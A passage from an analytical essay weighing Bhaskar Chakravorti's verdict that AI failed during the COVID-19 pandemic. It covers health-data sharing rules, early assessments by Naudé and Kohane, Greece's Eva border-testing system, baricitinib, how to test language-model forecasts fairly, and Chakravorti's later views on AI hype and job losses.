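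Records from different countries are also hard to combine. Intensive care registries, which collect data on critically ill patients, rarely match one another because each serves the needs of its own health system. *Using the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Common Data Model* reports that the pandemic exposed how much these differences limited international research. Luccioni and colleagues found a similar problem in forecasting, where countries differed in how they tested people and how they tracked and reported cases.

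Researchers can avoid some of the legal difficulties with a federated study, in which each hospital or region keeps its own data and outsiders get only controlled access or summary results. *International electronic health record-derived post-acute sequelae profiles of COVID-19 patients* used this approach with 277 hospitals in France, Germany, Italy, Singapore and the United States. It studied the after-effects of COVID-19 and did not test a diagnostic tool, but it shows that researchers could work across borders without a new treaty.

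The WHO Pandemic Agreement, the main new treaty, does little for prediction models. The World Health Assembly adopted it in May 2025 but left an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits for further negotiation, with a draft due in May 2026. Countries could not sign the agreement until the assembly adopted the annex. Under the planned system, countries would share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and participating manufacturers would provide part of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests in return. A virus's genetic sequence helps scientists design a vaccine or a laboratory test, but a model that predicts who will need intensive care has to learn from patients' ages, symptoms, test results and outcomes, which the annex was not designed to cover.

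The European Health Data Space comes much closer to what Chakravorti wanted, though only within Europe. This EU regulation, in force since March 2025, covers the use of patient records for research and for treating people in another member state. Researchers will be able to apply for a permit to use health data, including for training and testing algorithms. They will analyse the data in a secure environment and take away only anonymous results. Most of the rules on research use are due to apply from March 2029, and those for some kinds of data, such as genetic data, from 2031.

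Legal access will not make the records complete, as the gaps in N3C's data showed even within one country.

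## Was the pandemic a fair lesson about AI hype?

Chakravorti's essay prompted little published debate. FinRegLab, a US non-profit that studies technology in finance, summarised it briefly, stressing the data problems and two of the remedies: merging datasets and clarifying international rules for sharing them. The Living Library, an online digest of writing on governance, also listed the essay, and neither disputed it.

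Techopedia's *How AI Might Save, Not Destroy, the Human Race* seems to use the argument more hopefully. It names data quality, bias, human error and global coordination as the challenges to address if AI is to help in a health crisis. These are very close to the essay's four causes, and Digital Planet's *In the News* page lists the article. It is unclear how often scholars have cited the essay. No prominent rebuttal seems to have appeared, probably in part because the verdict was familiar by March 2022.

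### The same verdict in 2020

Less than two months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, Wim Naudé of RWTH Aachen University in Germany concluded in *Artificial intelligence vs COVID-19* (2020) that AI had "not yet been impactful" against the disease. Naudé blamed both a lack of data and an excess of it.

The lack of data was most obvious in models for individual patients. Naudé describes one that predicted the risk of death from the records of 29 patients at a hospital in Wuhan. Another predicted which patients would develop acute respiratory distress syndrome, a dangerous form of lung failure. Its reported accuracy was 80 per cent, but it was trained on data from only 53 patients at two Chinese hospitals.

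The excess made forecasting harder. As the virus spread, so did social media posts about it, and forecasters had to filter out more noise before they could see a trend. An earlier service, Google Flu Trends, had estimated flu levels from people's web searches and become a well-known failure. Most COVID-19 forecasters therefore kept to SIR models, which divide a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people and calculate how many move from one group to the next. These models need far less data than programs that have to learn the pattern from the data.

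Naudé thought it unlikely that anyone would solve the data problems in time to help much in that pandemic. He was largely right about diagnosis, but too pessimistic about vaccines. He expected them to come too late to be of much use because testing could take up to 18 months, but countries began vaccinating people less than eight months after his paper appeared.

Some developers were cautious too, so the exaggeration did not always begin with the people who built the tools. COVID-Net, an early deep learning program for chest X-rays, had been trained on images from about 13,000 patients with various lung conditions, but its makers still described it as "by no means a production-ready solution".

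Isaac Kohane, who chaired the biomedical informatics department at Harvard Medical School, gave a harsher assessment later in 2020. In a talk reported in Jercich's *Why AI fell short in slowing the spread of COVID-19*, he called some of the results "anti-constructive". He said most of the data shared in the first three months were only counts of cases and deaths, and that the information hospitals did share on how patients' illnesses developed came from single institutions. He also said that a system from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, had done poorly at predicting how severe a patient's illness would become.

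So Kohane and Naudé had identified Chakravorti's first cause, bad datasets, well before he did. Naudé also saw a risk in fixing them, which is a serious objection to any plan for pooling health data in a hurry. He accepted that authorities might have to collect more personal data than many people would like, but feared that governments would keep using their new surveillance powers after the emergency. If people lost trust in the authorities as a result, they might be less willing to follow health advice.

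### Who raised the first alarm?

A year after the essay, Chakravorti gave AI more credit. In his March 2023 column, *Look at AI, not ChatGPT*, he still counts the attempts to diagnose COVID-19 with AI as failures, but he argues that people had forgotten what AI did at the beginning and end of the acute pandemic. At the beginning, he says, programs that collect information from the internet detected the outbreak before World Health Organization staff did.

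The claim is defensible, but the lead was small. HealthMap, an automated system at Boston Children's Hospital, issued an alert on 30 December 2019. According to Naudé, a scientist at the Program for Monitoring Emerging Diseases, a network run by people, issued one about 30 minutes later. Naudé calls HealthMap's alert "one of the first alarms", which is more careful than calling it the first.

Half an hour could hardly have changed the course of the pandemic. This kind of program also depends on people, because it searches for reports already posted online. Doctors in Wuhan had to notice the unusual pneumonia cases before any software could find reports of them. Automated searching may still be valuable where nobody is watching, or where there are too many reports for people to read. But the events of 30 December are weak evidence of that value, because people were watching and reached the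 same conclusion almost at once.

The column's claim about the end of the pandemic is harder to check. Chakravorti writes that AI helped researchers understand the virus and predict how to provoke an immune response, and that it was "key" to choosing clinical trial sites and analysing the results. He does not estimate how much time this saved. Livieratos, Kagadis and colleagues (2025), in *AI Methods Tailored to Influenza, RSV, HIV, and SARS-CoV-2*, likewise count computer-based drug discovery and vaccine design among the most impactful early uses of AI in the pandemic. But their review maps the methods researchers used and does not pool the results to measure the methods' effect. Only nine of its 53 studies concern COVID-19.

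### Two uses with measurable results

Better evidence against a general verdict of failure comes from Greece. When the country reopened to tourists in the summer of 2020, it could test only some of them at the border. It used an AI system called Eva to choose whom to test, based on details travellers gave before arriving and on recent test results.

Suppose an airport has 100 tests a day and receives equal numbers of travellers from two countries. Four per cent of those from country A are infected, and 1 per cent of those from country B. If staff test people at random, they will find an average of 2.5 infections a day. If they test only travellers from country A, they will find an average of four, but they will miss any surge in infections from country B. A good system has to use most of its tests on groups where infections seem likely and some on groups about which little is known.

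Eva's developers estimated that it found considerably more infected travellers than random testing would have with the same number of tests. They had to estimate the random-testing result because Greece could not observe both approaches under the same conditions. Still, Eva was used to make real decisions during the pandemic, unlike most of the models in the two large reviews.

Eva also avoided several problems that had undermined the diagnostic tools. Greece collected the data itself in one format, so Eva did not need to merge records from many hospitals. Its labels were laboratory results, and new ones arrived every day, so the system could correct itself as infection rates changed. Chakravorti recommended this kind of constant revision in his 2022 year-end column.

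The second case is baricitinib, an existing drug for rheumatoid arthritis. Researchers used AI to search for treatments and proposed it for COVID-19 early in 2020. That April, Naudé listed it only as a candidate. Large randomised trials later found that it reduced deaths among hospitalised patients, and it became an accepted treatment.

Here the AI could be unreliable without endangering anyone, because its output was only a suggestion and the drug was then tested in trials. Doctors who prescribe baricitinib don't have to trust the program that suggested it. But doctors would act directly on a diagnostic model's output, so it gets no such independent check unless somebody organises one. This may be the best explanation of why AI did better in the search for drugs than in patient care.

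But one success is not enough to tell how often such searches work. Another team used machine learning to pick out the antiviral atazanavir, which Naudé also mentions, but it never became a standard treatment for COVID-19. To judge the method fairly, one would need to count all the drugs AI proposed and compare them with the drugs experts proposed without it.

Hospitals and governments could also adopt AI without good evidence that it worked. Infrared cameras at Chinese airports and stations scanned up to 200 people a minute and picked out anyone with a temperature above 37.3°C, sometimes using facial recognition. Naudé reports criticism that such cameras are inadequate for people wearing glasses and cannot show whether COVID-19 caused a fever. He expected wider use of this sort of AI because, unlike a diagnostic model, it did not need data on past COVID-19 patients. Widespread use would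 therefore have been a poor measure of success.

### Does the lesson apply to newer AI?

The failures of 2020 are a poor guide to what current AI can do, because the AI of 2026 differs greatly from the models that Chakravorti judged. A diagnostic model of 2020 started with almost no knowledge and had to learn from a few hundred patients or a doubtful collection of scans. A large language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text before an outbreak begins, so it can read reports, summarise research and write software from the first day.

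They are a better guide to how people should test it. Forecasting is a good example. In 2025 Google researchers described a system in which a language model writes a forecasting program, scores it on past data and keeps revising the most successful versions. Several of the resulting programs predicted COVID-19 hospital admissions more accurately than the main US forecast ensemble, which combines predictions from many research teams. Ensembles are hard to beat because the errors of individual teams partly cancel out. The result is impressive, and no AI system could have produced it in 2020.

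But predicting past admissions is easier than forecasting during an outbreak, even if the program never sees the admissions it has to predict. Suppose hospitals report 800 admissions for a week and later correct the figure to 1,000. A researcher who tests a program a year later may give it the corrected figure, while forecasters at the time had only the 800. The researcher can also try many programs and report the best, whereas a health department must choose one before it knows which will do well. In a fair test, the researcher would choose the program in advance and give it only the data available on each date.

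A new virus is also harder to forecast because there is no past data on it. Forecasters had several years of COVID-19 admissions to learn from by 2025, but none in March 2020. Naudé quotes a description of the pandemic as "the kryptonite of modern Artificial intelligence", because programs that rely on past behaviour struggle when something unprecedented happens. A system that can quickly write and test new forecasting software might adapt sooner than the teams of 2020 did, but we can't tell that from its score on a familiar disease.

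Much of the earlier research had the same limitation. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for the Next Pandemic*, a summary of a broad literature review, reports that many COVID-19 studies using AI were done after the fact. It cites projections from traditional models as an example of work that did inform public health decisions.

Livieratos and colleagues are more enthusiastic about forecasting and credit AI with several improvements. In one flu study, combining several models reduced the average error by 12 per cent compared with standard regression. They also report that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has used language-processing software to search written reports for possible side effects of COVID-19 vaccines. The task is modest but realistic, because staff can check what the software finds.

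The same review acknowledges that some of the old problems remain. Data differ from place to place, and models often do worse with new groups of patients or in new hospitals. Test scores can overstate a model's usefulness if some of the test material was in its training data. The duplicated chest scans caused essentially this problem, which is harder to rule out for a language model trained on much of the internet.

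Language models can also make a kind of mistake that the older tools could not. In one case the review describes, GPT-3.5 confidently recommended the wrong treatment for cryptococcal meningitis, a life-threatening infection, and GPT-4, which was supposed to check the answer, missed the error. Both models are now obsolete, so the case is weak evidence of how often current ones make such mistakes. The weakness in the safety check may persist, since a second model will not catch an error if it shares the first one's misconceptions.

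The review repeats the optimism of 2020 on one subject, suggesting that AI could detect respiratory infections from subtle changes in a person's voice and might outperform traditional testing in poorer regions. Coppock and colleagues had already shown that, for COVID-19, most of the apparent accuracy of this approach came from symptoms. Newer models may detect more from voices, but any claim that they do should be held to the same test. The idea's continued appeal suggests that researchers have only partly learned the pandemic's lesson.

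### Chakravorti's later views on hype

In 2023, Chakravorti complained that people were excited about the wrong kind of AI. In the March column, he mocked Microsoft and Google for rushing out chatbots and blamed journalists, himself included, for covering little else. AlphaFold had received far less attention, partly because its significance was harder to grasp and it had no immediately usable product. He thought this mattered because media coverage influences where money and talent go. *How GPT Mania Could Harm AI Innovation* made the same point about the race to build chatbots, which he feared could divert resources from more socially useful work.

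This criticism differs from the one in the essay. Hundreds of research teams worked on pandemic tools that were meant to be socially useful, but many of the tools failed because the data and testing were poor. More attention to health would not have been enough, as Chakravorti partly acknowledged when he called for open data, privacy protection and regulatory oversight.

Chakravorti's *AI's Trust Problem* (Harvard Business Review, 2024) lists 12 concerns, including bias, disinformation, job losses, environmental damage and the tendency of language models to make things up. He proposes training and empowering people to manage AI tools. This makes people the main safeguard, although his pandemic essay counted human error among the causes of failure. The two positions are compatible if people are well trained and have time to check the AI's work, but hospital staff had little time for that in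 the spring of 2020. The article's summary does not mention the pandemic.

His tone became much darker in March 2026, when Foreign Policy published his essay with a title putting a "high probability" on an AI "doomsday". He seems to mean a broad social crisis rather than human extinction specifically. Chakravorti (2026) describes a convergence of technological, economic, geopolitical and institutional risks, according to the magazine's summary. According to Digital Planet's summary of the essay, *As an AI Scholar, I Am Now Putting a High Probability*, he also draws on historic crises caused by a lack of direction and uncontrolled spending. Neither summary mentions the pandemic. In another Foreign Policy summary, dated a day later, Chakravorti compares AI with nuclear weapons, whose early years also brought brinkmanship and inadequate institutions.

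One can consistently think that AI failed in 2020 and became dangerous by 2026, because the technology changed so much in between. Both arguments also involve weak institutions. In the first they prevented AI from helping, and in the second they leave society unprepared for what it can do. But the warning, at least as these summaries present it, includes no number, date or precise outcome, so nobody could check it the way researchers checked the pandemic models.

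His forecast about jobs is much more specific. In *The prophet of the 'Wired Belt' says capitalism is finally eating itself*, Chakravorti (2026) reports that Digital Planet's index of 784 occupations estimates that 9.3 million US jobs and $757 billion in annual income are at risk within five years. The index projects that AI will displace 55.2 per cent of computer programmers. He concedes that some executives may be using AI as an excuse for job cuts. He wants companies to test for bias before introducing AI and to keep human judgement for important decisions.

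Chakravorti writes that the data "confirmed" his belief that the threat was real and that geography mattered. But the figures for jobs at risk are a model's projections, which cannot confirm that the model is right. Researchers will have to compare the projections with actual job losses in those occupations and cities by 2031.
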